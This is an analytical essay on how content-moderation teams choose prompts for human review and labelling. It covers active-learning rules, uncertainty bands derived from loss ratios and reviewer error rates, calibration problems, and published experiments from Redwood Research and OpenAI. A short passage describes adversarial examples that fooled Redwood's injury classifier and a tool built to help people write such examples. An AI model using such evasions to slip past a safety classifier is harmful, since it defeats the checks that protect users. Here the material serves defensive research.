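### Where information and risk reduction part company

Suppose a new phrase starts to appear in prompts. It is either the name of a video game or a code word for an illegal gun, and another 1,000 prompts containing it will arrive over the next week. They are either all harmful or all harmless, and the probability that they are harmful is 2%. Without a label, the system would block them all, at an expected loss of 980 units. One correct label would prevent that loss by showing whether the prompts are harmful. Yet the label carries only 0.14 bits of information, because it is almost certain to be "harmless".

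Another prompt might have a 50% chance of being harmful and resemble nothing else in the traffic. A correct label for it carries 1 bit, about seven times as much as the label in the previous example, but saves only half a unit. Ranking by bits would send reviewers this prompt first.

EPIG would avoid that mistake because it accounts for the 1,000 future prompts, but it goes wrong when two groups are equally large. If another new phrase also appears in 1,000 prompts but has a 50% chance of being harmful, EPIG scores it about seven times as high as the phrase with a 2% chance, even though a correct label on it would save 500 units, about half as much as a label on the other phrase.

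The table compares the rules for three prompts, assuming that 1,000 similar prompts will follow each one and that the label is correct. The last two columns include only the loss saved on those later prompts.

| Prompt | Entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) | Information about one similar prompt (bits) | Units saved if a miss costs 100 | Units saved if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-picking question, every model at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
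| Slang prompt, half the models at 0.05 and half at 0.95 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0 | 405 |
| New phrase, 2% chance that all uses are harmful | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 980 | 20 |

A label on the slang prompt has a value of zero, even though the classifier would learn a lot from it. Whichever half of the committee is right, at least 5% of such prompts are harmful, and the system blocks any prompt whose probability of harm is above about 1%. More labels would therefore make the scores more accurate without changing any automatic decision. They could lead the system to release slang prompts only if the rate of harm were below 1% under some plausible model. When both errors carry a loss of 1 unit, the threshold is 50% and the same label reduces the loss by 405 units.

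Houlsby and colleagues defended information as a goal on the grounds that people often don't know the losses in advance, or want a model that performs well under many different losses. That is a good reason to use BALD or EPIG for a classifier that serves several products with different thresholds. The argument is weaker for a single product with a fixed threshold, because the operator has already committed to a ratio between the losses.

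A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so some researchers ask people richer questions. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) had annotators pick the strongest example from a list and label it, which can yield up to 3 bits with a list of four. They estimated that this takes about 6.5 seconds for words expressing positive or negative feeling, compared with 4.4 seconds for a plain label, and proposed choosing questions by expected bits per second. A moderation team could use expected risk reduction per second instead, because maximizing bits might just collect information faster that doesn't help reduce risk.

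### Calculating the expected risk reduction

Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning Through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, proposed choosing the example whose label would most reduce future error. Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, applied this idea to errors with unequal costs and subtracted the cost of labelling. Adapted to prompt review, the calculation has five steps:

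1. Take a sample of recent traffic to represent the prompts expected before the next retraining. For each prompt, calculate the expected loss of the better action, min(100p, 1 − p), and add these up.
2. Pick a candidate prompt and imagine that a reviewer calls it harmful. Update the classifier with that label, rescore the sample and recalculate the total loss.
3. Do the same for an imagined verdict of "harmless".
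4. Average the two new totals, weighting each by the probability of that verdict. Subtract this average from the total in step 1 to get the expected risk reduction.
5. Repeat for the other candidates, send the best one to a reviewer, retrain on the real verdict and start again.

As a formula, with L(D) for the total expected loss after training on the labelled data D:

expected risk reduction of x = L(D) − Σ P(y | x) × L(D plus x with label y)

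The sum runs over the two possible verdicts y. If the sample is smaller than the expected traffic, the operator scales the result up.

For the phrase with a 2% chance of being harmful, the current expected loss is 980 units. There is a 6.7% chance that the illustrative reviewer would say "harmful". That answer would raise the chance that the phrase is a code word to about 27%, and the system would keep blocking the prompts, at an expected loss of 731 units. There is a 93.3% chance that the reviewer would say "harmless", which would lower the chance of a code word to about 0.2%. The system would then release the prompts, at an expected loss of 214 units. The weighted average of the two losses is 249 units, so a review by this fallible reviewer would reduce the expected loss by 731 units, about three quarters of the reduction from a perfect label.

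The review also decides what happens to the prompt itself, which adds the value v(p) from the previous section, adjusted for the reviewer's mistakes. Kapoor and Horvitz (2009), in *Breaking Boundaries*, noted that researchers had usually treated gathering facts about a single case and gathering labels for training as separate phases, and proposed a method that considers both at once. All the value of reviewing the isolated prompt comes from the decision on that prompt, while nearly all the value of reviewing the new phrase comes from its effect on later traffic.

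#### Choosing the right loss

The formula for the loss can change the ranking. Kapoor and colleagues estimated the loss on an unlabelled item as (R₁₂ + R₂₁) × p(1 − p), where the two R terms are the costs of the two kinds of error. With costs of 100 and 1, this gives 1.98 units for a prompt scored at 2% and 25.25 for one scored at 50%. The better action for each prompt has an expected loss of only 0.98 and 0.5, respectively. Their formula is correct for a system that picks its action at random, blocking a prompt with a 2% score 2% of the time. A system that always takes the better action should use min(100p, 1 − p), which peaks near 1%, whereas their formula peaks at 50%.

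Houlsby and colleagues also found that the method can choose "safe" examples that provide little information. This happens when its total gives too much weight to errors on examples that people have already labelled. Counting only the loss on future traffic avoids the problem.

Valuing a label only by the decisions it changes also has a drawback. Roy and McCallum tried two measures of future error: the number of wrong classifications, and log loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the correct answer. Log loss worked well, but counting wrong classifications did no better than random selection, and they could not explain why. This is probably because one more label rarely moves any prompt across the threshold, so nearly all candidates have an expected benefit of zero and small errors in the estimates determine the ranking. Log loss reflects any improvement in the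 probabilities, even when no decision changes.

The same difficulty affects the phrase with a 50% chance of being harmful. One "harmless" verdict from the illustrative reviewer lowers the chance to 9.5% and a second lowers it to 1.1%, which is still above the threshold. It takes a third to bring the chance below the threshold, to about 0.1%. Three independent reviews would save an average of about 379 units, but the algorithm assigns the first one a future value of zero. One remedy is to evaluate small sets of labels together. Another, which takes less computation, is to use expected risk reduction where it is clearly above zero and break ties with EPIG.

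Kapoor and colleagues suggested stopping when the most valuable remaining label would save less than it costs, but warned that this rule can stop too early for the same reason.

#### Making the calculation affordable

Applied literally, the algorithm is very slow. With 10,000 candidates and a traffic sample of 100,000 prompts, each round requires 20,000 retrainings and 2 billion new scores. Roy and McCallum described several shortcuts:

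- Update the classifier with the one imagined label instead of training it again from the beginning. Their classifier, naive Bayes, mostly counts words, so adding a document changes only a few counts.
- Rescore only the prompts that the label is likely to affect, such as those that share words with the candidate.
- Consider a random subset of candidates, or use a cheaper rule to discard the unpromising ones first. In their newsgroup experiments, they drew 250 candidates at each step.
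- Estimate the future loss from a few hundred examples.

With 250 candidates and a traffic sample of 500, each round needs 500 small updates and 250,000 scores. Roy and McCallum argued that the computing time is worthwhile because people take 30 seconds or more to label a document, while their program typically took less than a second to choose one. Kapoor and colleagues also used a quick approximate update for each imagined label, because the more accurate method would have required refitting the model twice for every candidate.

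Updating a modern language model for each imagined verdict would take far more computation than changing a few word counts. EPIG avoids these repeated updates by using the current committee to estimate how the labels of two prompts are related. *When, Where, How* (2026) also avoids retraining, by using a model with fixed parameters that makes predictions about a table from labelled rows in its input. The software adds a row with an imagined label to the input and compares the predictions before and after. The resulting measure is zero exactly when no possible label would change the target prediction. Since language models can also use labelled examples in their input, an operator could try the same approach with prompts.

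### Can the classifier's own uncertainty be trusted?

All these rules depend on probabilities from the classifier that the labels are supposed to improve. The expected-risk-reduction algorithm uses these probabilities twice, to predict the reviewer's verdict and to estimate the loss on future traffic. It therefore undervalues labels most where the classifier is confidently wrong.

Suppose the classifier gives the new phrase a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The system would let the 1,000 prompts through at an apparent expected loss of 10 units, so even a perfect label could save at most 10. If 2% of phrases with such scores are actually code words, the expected loss is 2,000 units. The algorithm has undervalued the label by a factor of 200 and will probably select other items for labeling first.

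Lewis and Gale warned that a single classifier tends to underestimate its true uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues defined their loss using the true probability of each label, then substituted the model's estimate because the true probability was unknown. Roy and McCallum admitted that using the current classifier to estimate the true labels "may seem counter-intuitive", but thought it reasonable because the most useful labels usually agree with the classifier's current predictions for most of the data. That argument works for a classifier that is roughly right and needs refinement, but it is little help when a new phrase has a harmful meaning that appears nowhere in the training data.

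Naive Bayes tends to produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so Roy and McCallum trained three classifiers on different resamples of the labels and averaged their scores. Where the data were unclear, the classifiers often disagreed and the average was less extreme. This method, called bagging, can reveal uncertainty that comes from having few labels, but not a danger that none of the labels reflect, because every resample lacks it too.

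An operator can check the premise by comparing the algorithm's predictions with the reviewers' labels. If the algorithm predicted that reviewers would call 7% of a group of prompts harmful and they called 20% harmful, its estimates for similar prompts are unreliable. This check covers only prompts that the algorithm selected, so the operator also needs random audits to find errors among the rest.

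### Estimating uncertainty in language models

Researchers can estimate a language model's uncertainty from the confidence it states in words, the probability it assigns to the answer "harmful", or the variation among its answers when it is asked the same question several times. *From Selection to Generation*, a survey of active learning with language models (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), describes work that uses the last method. Instead of measuring uncertainty, other researchers prompt a language model to rank unlabelled examples by how useful they would be.

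Counting sampled answers is too coarse for a threshold near 1%. If a model answers "harmful" 2% of the time, there is about a two-thirds chance that 20 samples will contain no such answer. Averaging the model's probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did, uses more of the information in each sample.

Sampling also mixes the two sorts of uncertainty. A model may give varying answers because a prompt is ambiguous or because the training data contained few prompts like it. All the answers come from the same parameters, so the spread among them cannot replace the disagreement between models that BALD requires. Training several models on different resamples of the data would approximate that disagreement better but take more compute. A less compute-intensive experiment would give one model different sets of labelled examples in its input and measure how much the score changes.

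Agreement among answers can also be misleading. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems, treating each model's most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the collapse, as training reinforced the models' mistakes. When the researchers left out the wrong majority answers, training remained stable.

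Correcting some of those mistakes helped much more than correcting others. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the training signal from the majority answer and the signal from the correct one. The difference is zero when the majority is right, and choosing the examples where it was largest gave the best results of the methods they compared. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so they trained two small networks to predict this difference. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other how much a correction would change the training signal. Both use the model's internal activations, the way its answers cluster and the length of its responses, and both learn from each new batch of correct labels.

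A moderation team could train a similar predictor on its reviewers' past verdicts. The estimated value of a label would then depend on where the classifier had been wrong before as well as on its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and logic, where answers are objectively right or wrong, but in moderation a verdict that contradicts the classifier may be a mistake. At a score of 2%, for example, most of the illustrative reviewer's "harmful" verdicts are wrong. A predictor trained on single verdicts would learn to give high values to prompts that confuse reviewers, so the team should get a second opinion on verdicts that contradict the classifier before using them for training.

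## Which range of scores should go to reviewers

A common rule for live traffic is to fix a range of scores in advance, called the uncertainty band, and send people the prompts that fall inside it. The system decides the rest. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation software, describes a version in which a person sees only the content that scores close to the threshold. With the illustrative losses, the band runs from about 0.056% to 8.7%, so despite its name it excludes scores around 50%, where the classifier is least sure.

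### Deriving the band

A review can reduce the expected loss on a prompt only if at least one possible verdict would change what the system does. The scores where this is true are easiest to find using odds. For a score of p, the odds of harm are p/(1 − p), so a score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. With a loss of 100 for allowing a harmful prompt and 1 for blocking a harmless one, the system blocks a prompt when its odds of harm are above 1 to 100.

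In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (chance of that verdict on a harmful prompt ÷ chance of it on a harmless one)

The illustrative reviewer labels 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones "harmful", so a "harmful" verdict multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by 0.90/0.05 = 18. A "harmless" verdict, which the reviewer gives to the other 10% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones, divides those odds by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5.

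If the system would let a prompt through, only a "harmful" verdict can change the outcome. That verdict multiplies the odds by 18, which raises them above 1/100 if they started above 1 to 1,800, a score above 1/1,801 ≈ 0.056%. If the system would block the prompt, only a "harmless" verdict can change the outcome. That verdict divides the odds by 9.5, which lowers them below 1/100 if they started below 9.5 to 100, a score below 9.5/109.5 ≈ 8.7%.

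The pesticide question, at 2%, is inside the band; the soup recipe, at 0.01%, is below it; and the slang prompt, at 50%, is far above it.

These limits apply to a single review. If the system waits for two independent verdicts that agree, the factors become 18² = 324 and 9.5² ≈ 90, and the band widens to between 0.003% and 47%.

### How costs and accuracy move the band

A review saves almost nothing at the edges of the band, so any cost of reviewing makes the band narrower. For a prompt that would otherwise pass, a review saves 90p − 0.05(1 − p) units, which is the harm the reviewer catches minus the loss from harmless prompts the reviewer wrongly stops. For a prompt the system would otherwise block, a review saves 0.95(1 − p) − 10p units. Setting each expression equal to the cost of a review gives the new edges.

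| Cost of one review (units) | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056% | 8.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 7.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.33% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.61% | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.89% | 1.8% |

If a review costs more than about 0.84, no prompt is worth reviewing for the decision alone. The pesticide question is already not worth reviewing at a cost of 0.75, since a review of it saves only 0.73. Even a cost of 0.1 triples the lower edge of the range. Because harm is rare, a calibrated classifier gives most prompts very low scores, so raising that edge may remove a large part of the queue.

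The next table shows how the free-review band changes with the ratio between the losses and with the reviewer's accuracy.

| Loss from a missed harmful prompt | Reviewer recognises (harmful / harmless) | Threshold | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% / 95% | 50% | 5.3% to 90.5% |
| 10 | 90% / 95% | 9.1% | 0.55% to 48.7% |
| 100 | 90% / 95% | 0.99% | 0.056% to 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% / 95% | 0.10% | 0.0056% to 0.94% |
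| 100 | 70% / 80% | 0.99% | 0.28% to 2.6% |
| 100 | 99% / 99% | 0.99% | 0.010% to 49.7% |

Raising the loss from a miss moves the whole band towards zero, but the odds at its upper edge are always 18 × 9.5 = 171 times the odds at its lower edge. A score of 50% is inside the band only if a miss is less than 9.5 times as bad as a wrongly blocked prompt.

The range of scores worth sending to a reviewer depends on the reviewer's error rates. A lower false-alarm rate mainly extends the range downwards, because a "harmful" verdict is then stronger evidence of harm. Cutting that rate from 5% to 1% lowers the bottom edge to 0.011% and barely moves the top. A lower miss rate mainly extends the range upwards. A reviewer who missed 2% of harmful prompts instead of 10% could usefully check scores up to about 32%. An operator who wants reviewers to unblock more wrongly blocked prompts should therefore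 train them to miss fewer harmful ones, because that makes a "harmless" verdict safe to act on.

### Chow's rule for declining to classify

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an item instead of classifying it. The system should reject an item when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from rejecting it.

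*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for when every error has a loss of 1 and a rejection, which sends the case to a reviewer, has a loss of c. The system rejects whenever the most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c. With two classes and c = 0.1, it rejects scores from 10% to 90%. If c is above 0.5, it never rejects, because guessing the more probable of the two classes has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

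*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule for any set of losses. With losses of 100 and 1 and a rejection cost of 0.25, the system should reject, meaning send the prompt to a reviewer, when min(100p, 1 − p) is above 0.25. This covers scores from 0.25% to 75%. The band for the illustrative reviewer at the same cost is 0.33% to 6.4%. The lower edges are close, but the upper edges are far apart because a fixed rejection cost leaves out the reviewer's errors. At a score of 50%, the expected loss from the reviewer's misses would be far greater than the loss from blocking every prompt.

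Chow's rule gives the same uncertainty band once the cost of rejecting includes the reviewer's mistakes. That cost is then 0.25 + 10p + 0.05(1 − p), which rises with the score p. It is lower than min(100p, 1 − p) for scores between 0.33% and 6.4%.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject function, which gives the share of items rejected at each setting, because an item on the edge of rejection at a cost of c has a probability c of being misclassified. An operator can use the same logic to forecast misses without any labels. If the scores are accurate, a million unreviewed prompts with an average score of 0.01% should contain about 100 harmful ones.

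### When further checking stops paying

Chow's rule requires a number for the cost of a rejection. In *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, Andersen and Maalej (2022) proposed a stopping point that doesn't need one. They ranked texts by the classifier's uncertainty, replaced its answers with the correct ones starting with the most uncertain text, and plotted accuracy against the share of texts that a person had checked. The curve rises steeply and then flattens. If texts were checked at random, accuracy would rise in a straight line to 100%. They stop where the curve is furthest above that line and call this the saturation point.

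They tested the method on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, on film reviews and on newsgroup posts. With DistilBERT, a small language model, accuracy on the comments rose from 94.1% to 99.37% after people had checked 23.9% of them. (Accuracy here is micro-averaged F1, which equals the share of correct answers when each text has one label.) A person checking comments at random would have to read nearly four times as many to reach the same accuracy. More elaborate estimates of uncertainty hardly helped, since the model's ordinary scores reached 99.36% with 24.5% checked.

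These results mean that in 10,000 comments, the classifier makes about 590 errors, and checking 2,390 of the comments corrects about 527 of them. The other 63 errors are among the 7,610 comments that nobody checks, an error rate of 0.8%.

At the saturation point, the next comment in the queue is still about seven times as likely to be wrong as a random draw from the unread comments, which weakens the argument for stopping there. The curve has the same slope as the straight line at that point, so the next comment is about as likely to be wrong as an average comment was at the start, or 5.9%. Andersen and Maalej argued that going on would be less effective than checking at random. That holds for a random draw from the original 10,000 comments, but people have already read the ones most likely to be wrong.

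When reviewers should stop depends on how much damage a mistake does. If preventing a mistake is worth ten reviews, they should stop when one comment in ten is wrong. If it is worth 100 reviews, they should continue until only one in 100 is wrong. The saturation point is the same in both cases because it depends only on the shape of the curve. It is a reasonable default for a team that cannot estimate how much damage its errors do, but a poor one for rare and serious harms.

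The savings are also an upper estimate, since the simulated moderators never made a mistake. Reviewing about a quarter of the traffic would still mean reading about 239,000 comments a day on a platform that receives a million, a problem that Andersen and Maalej acknowledged.

### Bands in recent systems

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, studied how to choose both edges of a band when the number of reviews is limited. They assumed calibrated scores, perfect reviewers and equal losses for the two errors. Reviewing an item with score p is then worth min(p, 1 − p), and the best band is symmetrical around 50% however the scores are distributed. They suggested unequal losses as a possible extension.

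That omission limits what a safety team can learn from their simulations. They tried lower edges from 1% to 50% and upper edges from 50% to 99%, so they could not have found a band such as 0.056% to 8.7%. They set out to maximise the expected number of true positives, which in their formula does not depend on the upper edge, so an operator who followed that aim literally would flag everything. They noted that an operator could instead count all correct decisions, or weight the errors by how serious they are.

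Their score distributions show that the same band of scores can produce different workloads, depending on the mix of items. In their balanced example, half the items come from a low-scoring group and half from a high-scoring one, and about a fifth of all items would score between 0.056% and 8.7%. If the low-scoring group makes up 70% of the items, that share rises to about 29%.

They also showed that the band of scores to review depends on the performance measure. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the system flags. For a calibrated classifier, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so a classifier whose best F1 is 0.6 should flag items with at least a 30% probability of being harmful. A team that tunes its system for F1 in effect accepts this cutoff, whatever it believes about the relative harm of missing a harmful item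 and flagging a harmless one.

In several other recent systems, the range of scores sent to reviewers has no upper limit. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system that scores items for low quality, passes those below a threshold and sends the rest to people. Its operators choose the threshold to meet a target for false negatives, and they audit a sample of the items that pass. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates moderators who read the tweets scored as most hateful, as many as their working hours allow.

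Reviewing the highest-scoring items first makes sense if only a person may remove an item. Every unreviewed item then gets through, so a review saves 90p − 0.05(1 − p) at every score, and the saving grows with p. Reviewing the slang prompt at 50% would save about 45 units, compared with 1.75 for the pesticide question. The band has an upper edge only because the system in the running example can block prompts on its own.

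However, automatically removing the highest-scoring tweets would also remove many that a platform's hate speech rules allow. In the hate speech study, 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by score were offensive but did not attack a protected group. If wrongly removing a tweet is nearly as bad as leaving a hateful one up, human reviewers should read the tweets in that top 0.5%. This is consistent with the table of bands, where the band reaches 90.5% when the losses are equal.

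*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) used a model to predict whether reviewers would reject a proposed edit to a post on a programming site. Edits that score above a cutoff go to the front of the queue, and the study treats cutoffs of 40% to 60% as practical. If reviewers make no mistakes and unreviewed edits are accepted, a 40% cutoff makes sense when reading an edit is 40% as bad as accepting a bad one. That may be plausible for a badly worded edit, which someone can easily reverse. For harmful prompts, it would mean that one review is as bad as wrongly blocking 40 users.

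### The dispute over Redwood Research's classifier

The band shows which prompts to review to help make the decision. In 2021, a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prompted an argument about whether the same scores are also the best ones to label for training. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research's current project*, described an attempt to stop a language model that writes fan fiction from ever describing an injury. A classifier estimated how likely each continuation was to be safe, and the system kept generating continuations until one scored above a strict threshold.

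Shlegeris recommended labelling only snippets that the classifier had "just barely considered safe enough". With a threshold of 99% safe, labelling snippets below it would be pointless because the system rejects them anyway. Among accepted snippets, one rated 99.1% safe is nine times as likely to be unsafe as one rated 99.9% safe, if the classifier is calibrated. The argument assumes that unlabelled text is plentiful, that labels are scarce, and that the errors worth finding are snippets involving injury that the classifier accepts.

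The last assumption suited the project because the system could easily write another continuation when the classifier wrongly rejected a harmless one. A chatbot user whose harmless question is blocked has no such replacement, so the band in the running example extends both above and below the threshold.

A reader objected that the team should label snippets rated near 50%, where a label gives the most information. On this view, each snippet either contains an injury or doesn't, so a rating of 99% safe reflects only the model's uncertainty. Training should reduce that uncertainty where it is greatest, so that the model learns to tell injuries from harmless events in general. Some snippets below the threshold are also perfectly safe, and learning to recognise them would give the system more good text to choose from.

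Another reader replied that the goal was fewer errors at the threshold. A label that moves an injurious snippet from 50% safe to 0% removes no error, because the system would have rejected it anyway, whereas a label that moves one from 99.1% to 98.9% stops the system from accepting it. The objector answered that labeling a snippet at 50% doesn't change the decision on that snippet but can help the model classify others.

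A third participant tried to reconcile the two positions by asking how far one label moves the predictions. If retraining completely corrects the labelled example and affects nothing else, the label's benefit is the probability that the current decision is wrong multiplied by the harm from that error. For a snippet near 50%, the only possible correction is from "reject" to "accept", which is worth little when wrongly rejecting text does little harm. If retraining shifts predictions only slightly, a label can change a decision only when the score is already next to the threshold, however harmful the errors are. The participant pointed out that both models are simplistic and leave out generalisation, the effect of a label on other examples.

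The argument for labelling prompts scored near 50% is that the labels improve the classifier's scores on other prompts, which can reduce losses when those prompts score close to the blocking threshold. Suppose a prompt scored 50% shares a feature with 1,000 later prompts that each score 0.8%, just under the threshold. Without a label, the system lets all 1,000 through, at an expected loss of 800 units. A correct label of "harmful" would raise their scores to 1.5%, and the system would block them at an expected loss of 985 units. A correct label of "harmless" would lower their scores to 0.1%, and the system would let them through at an expected loss of 100 units. The two labels are equally likely, so the expected loss with a label is about 543 units. The label therefore saves about 257 units, even though it changes nothing for the labelled prompt itself.

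So labels on prompts that score near 50% can be the better choice, but all of their benefit comes from changing decisions on prompts close to the threshold. If what the classifier learns from them affects only other prompts that score around 50%, they have no benefit. Which range is better therefore depends on the classifier, and a team can test this by retraining on a batch of labels from each range and counting how many decisions change on held-out traffic. Shlegeris mentioned that the team had tried several active learning strategies but gave no results.

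Labelling near a strict threshold has a practical drawback that the thread did not discuss. Of 1,000 prompts scored 0.9%, only nine are harmful. The illustrative reviewer would label about eight of those harmful, along with about 50 harmless prompts, so roughly six in seven of the "harmful" labels would be wrong. Of 1,000 prompts scored 50%, the reviewer would label 475 harmful, and 450 of those labels would be right. A classifier that needs more examples of harm can learn from the second batch without further checks, but every "harmful" label in the first batch needs a second review.

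The project later focused on searching for failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a tool that helped people write examples that would fool the classifier, trained the classifier on those examples, and found that they could set very conservative thresholds. Such thresholds are practical when a system can discard harmless text with little loss. In prompt review, a much lower threshold means refusing many more ordinary users.

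### Miscalibrated scores

The edges of the band are probabilities, so the band works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Shlegeris described the Redwood classifier as "extremely uncalibrated"; when it displayed a 10% chance of injury, the real chance was much lower. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors.

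Small errors in the band's edges do little damage, because reviews there save little. If an operator sets the upper edge at 7% instead of 8.7%, reviewing the prompts left out would have saved at most 0.18 units each. Large errors in the scores do far more damage. Prompts scored 0.03% that are actually harmful 1% of the time fall below the band, so nobody reads them, although each review would save 0.85 units. Prompts scored 20% that are actually harmful 2% of the time fall above the band, so the system blocks them all.

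An operator can use labelled data to choose the edges of the range, instead of relying on the scores as probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that use the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged at every cutoff. The operator picks the two cutoffs with the lowest measured cost, or the lowest cost that keeps the share of items sent to reviewers under a limit. In theory this is equivalent to Chow's rule, but the paper cites studies in which the ROC approach did better than Chow's rule on real data.

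Checking this way is easy at the upper edge of the range but hard at the lower edge. At the upper edge, 8.7% of prompts are harmful, so about 115 labels contain ten harmful prompts. At the lower edge, the rate is 0.056%, so ten harmful prompts take about 18,000 labels, or 60 weeks at 300 labels a week, and they would be hard to pick out among the reviewer's roughly 900 false alarms.

Relying on calibrated scores can also exclude prompts that are worth reviewing. Suppose half the prompts scored 10% come from nurses and are harmful 1% of the time, while the other half are harmful 19% of the time. The score is calibrated because 10% of these prompts are harmful overall, but the band excludes all of them, even though reviewing the nurses' prompts would save 0.84 units each. Giving the classifier the information that separates the two groups fixes this, because the nurses' prompts will then score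 1% and fall inside the band.

### Confident errors outside the band

A band also misses any harmful prompt that the classifier labels safe with high confidence. Andersen and Maalej called such cases "unknown-unknowns" and concluded that nobody can expect to avoid every error without checking all the data by hand. In their experiments on the toxic comments, a simple neural network's confidence averaged 89.3% for wrong answers and 98.3% for correct ones, so many wrong answers were confident enough to fall outside a narrow band.

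The Redwood classifier accepted a passage in which a narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, with the effect one would expect, and another in which someone drops a baby while running. A reader who tried the public demonstration got an injury rating of only 0.15% for a story about a tyrant who threatens to mulch her opponents and whose workers carry out the threat. The demonstration's threshold was 10%, so a review band would have had to extend far below the threshold to include that story. These passages imply the injury without naming it, and a classifier that has not learned the implication can confidently rate them as safe.

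The system will miss some harmful prompts outside the band even if the classifier's scores are accurate. Suppose that 900,000 of a million prompts score below the band and that 40 of them are harmful, as the scores predict. Reviewing all 900,000 would catch 36 of the 40 and avoid 3,600 units of loss, but if the system acted on every verdict, it would wrongly block about 45,000 harmless prompts. Letting the 40 through is the right decision, given these losses and the reviewers' error rates. The danger is that 4,000 of the prompts below the band are harmful when the scores predict 40. Only random audits can reveal this, because reviews inside the band don't cover those prompts.

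A second classifier could help find confident errors if reviewers received the prompts that it scores as dangerous and the main classifier scores as safe. Shlegeris thought this would probably find mistakes more efficiently, but he also noted that any method for spotting likely mistakes could run in the live system as well. If the second classifier adds useful information, the operator can combine the two scores and apply the band to the result. Running both classifiers on all traffic may be too expensive. The operator could then use the second to choose which prompts to label for training, and train the first on those labels so that it learns to detect what the second does.

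### When harms differ in severity

So far we have assumed that every harmful prompt causes the same loss. Lykouris and Weng warned that when losses vary, the most borderline posts are not always the most worth reviewing. In their model, each post has its own loss, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign.

A band around an average net harm of zero would send reviewers the posts on which their time is worth least, as two types of post illustrate. The first has a net harm of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average is zero, so keeping it and removing it both have an expected loss of 0.5, which a perfect review saves. The second has a net harm of +30 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its average is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.1, well above zero, so the system removes it. But nine in ten of these posts are benign, so removal has an expected loss of 0.9, which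 a perfect review saves.

The illustrative reviewer's mistakes narrow the gap between the two types of post, but reviewing a borderline post still saves less, at 0.425 units compared with 0.555 for the other type. The second figure isn't higher because the reviewer lets through one in ten of the posts that carry a loss of 30 units.

If the classifier scores each kind of harm separately, the operator can use a different band for each. The band is 5.3% to 90.5% for a harm with a loss of 1, such as an insult, and about 0.19% to 24% for a harm with a loss of 30. At a score of 50%, the operator would send a possible insult to a reviewer but automatically block the more serious harm.

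Reach affects severity too. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* also ranked tweets by a combination of hatefulness and the logarithm of early engagement, so that a few viral tweets would not crowd out more hateful ones with smaller audiences. But if harm is proportional to the number of readers, the logarithm greatly understates how much more harm a widely read tweet does.

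Severity can also vary within one category, and then it matters which harmful prompts the reviewer misses. Suppose nine in ten harmful prompts each cause a loss of 10 units and the tenth causes a loss of 910, so the average is still 100. A reviewer who recognises 89% of the mild ones and 99% of the severe ones still recognises 90% overall. But the average loss per harmful prompt reviewed falls from 10 units to 1.9, because nearly all the missed prompts are mild. This makes a "harmless" verdict much safer to act on, so the upper edge of the band rises from 8.7% to 33%.

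## What experiments show about labels saved

To test whether a selection rule saves labels, a team can train the same classifier twice, once on labelled examples selected by the rule and once on the same number selected at random. The team can compare how many harmful examples each set contains and how accurate each classifier is. OpenAI ran such a comparison on real prompts in 2022. Google has since reported much larger savings on advertisements, but it changed the labellers as well as the selection rule. In some other experiments, selection helped only under certain conditions or not at all.

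### OpenAI's comparison with random selection

Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 prompts from production traffic, chose about 2,000 for people to label, and added the labelled prompts to the training set. They ran this procedure once with random selection and once with their active learning strategy, which combined random prompts, prompts with high scores, and prompts with scores near 0.5.

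About 40% of the prompts the active strategy selected were undesired in at least one category, versus 3.4% of the random ones. Annotators therefore read about 2.5 prompts for each undesired one they found, compared with about 29 under random selection. The last two columns of the table convert these percentages into numbers of prompts, assuming they apply to all of the roughly 6,000 labels in each run.

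| Category | Random | Active | Multiplier | Found at random | Found by active strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 89 | 1,532 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 14 | 145 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 10 | 185 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 2 | 40 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 29 | 595 |
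| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 15 | 256 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 33 | 385 |
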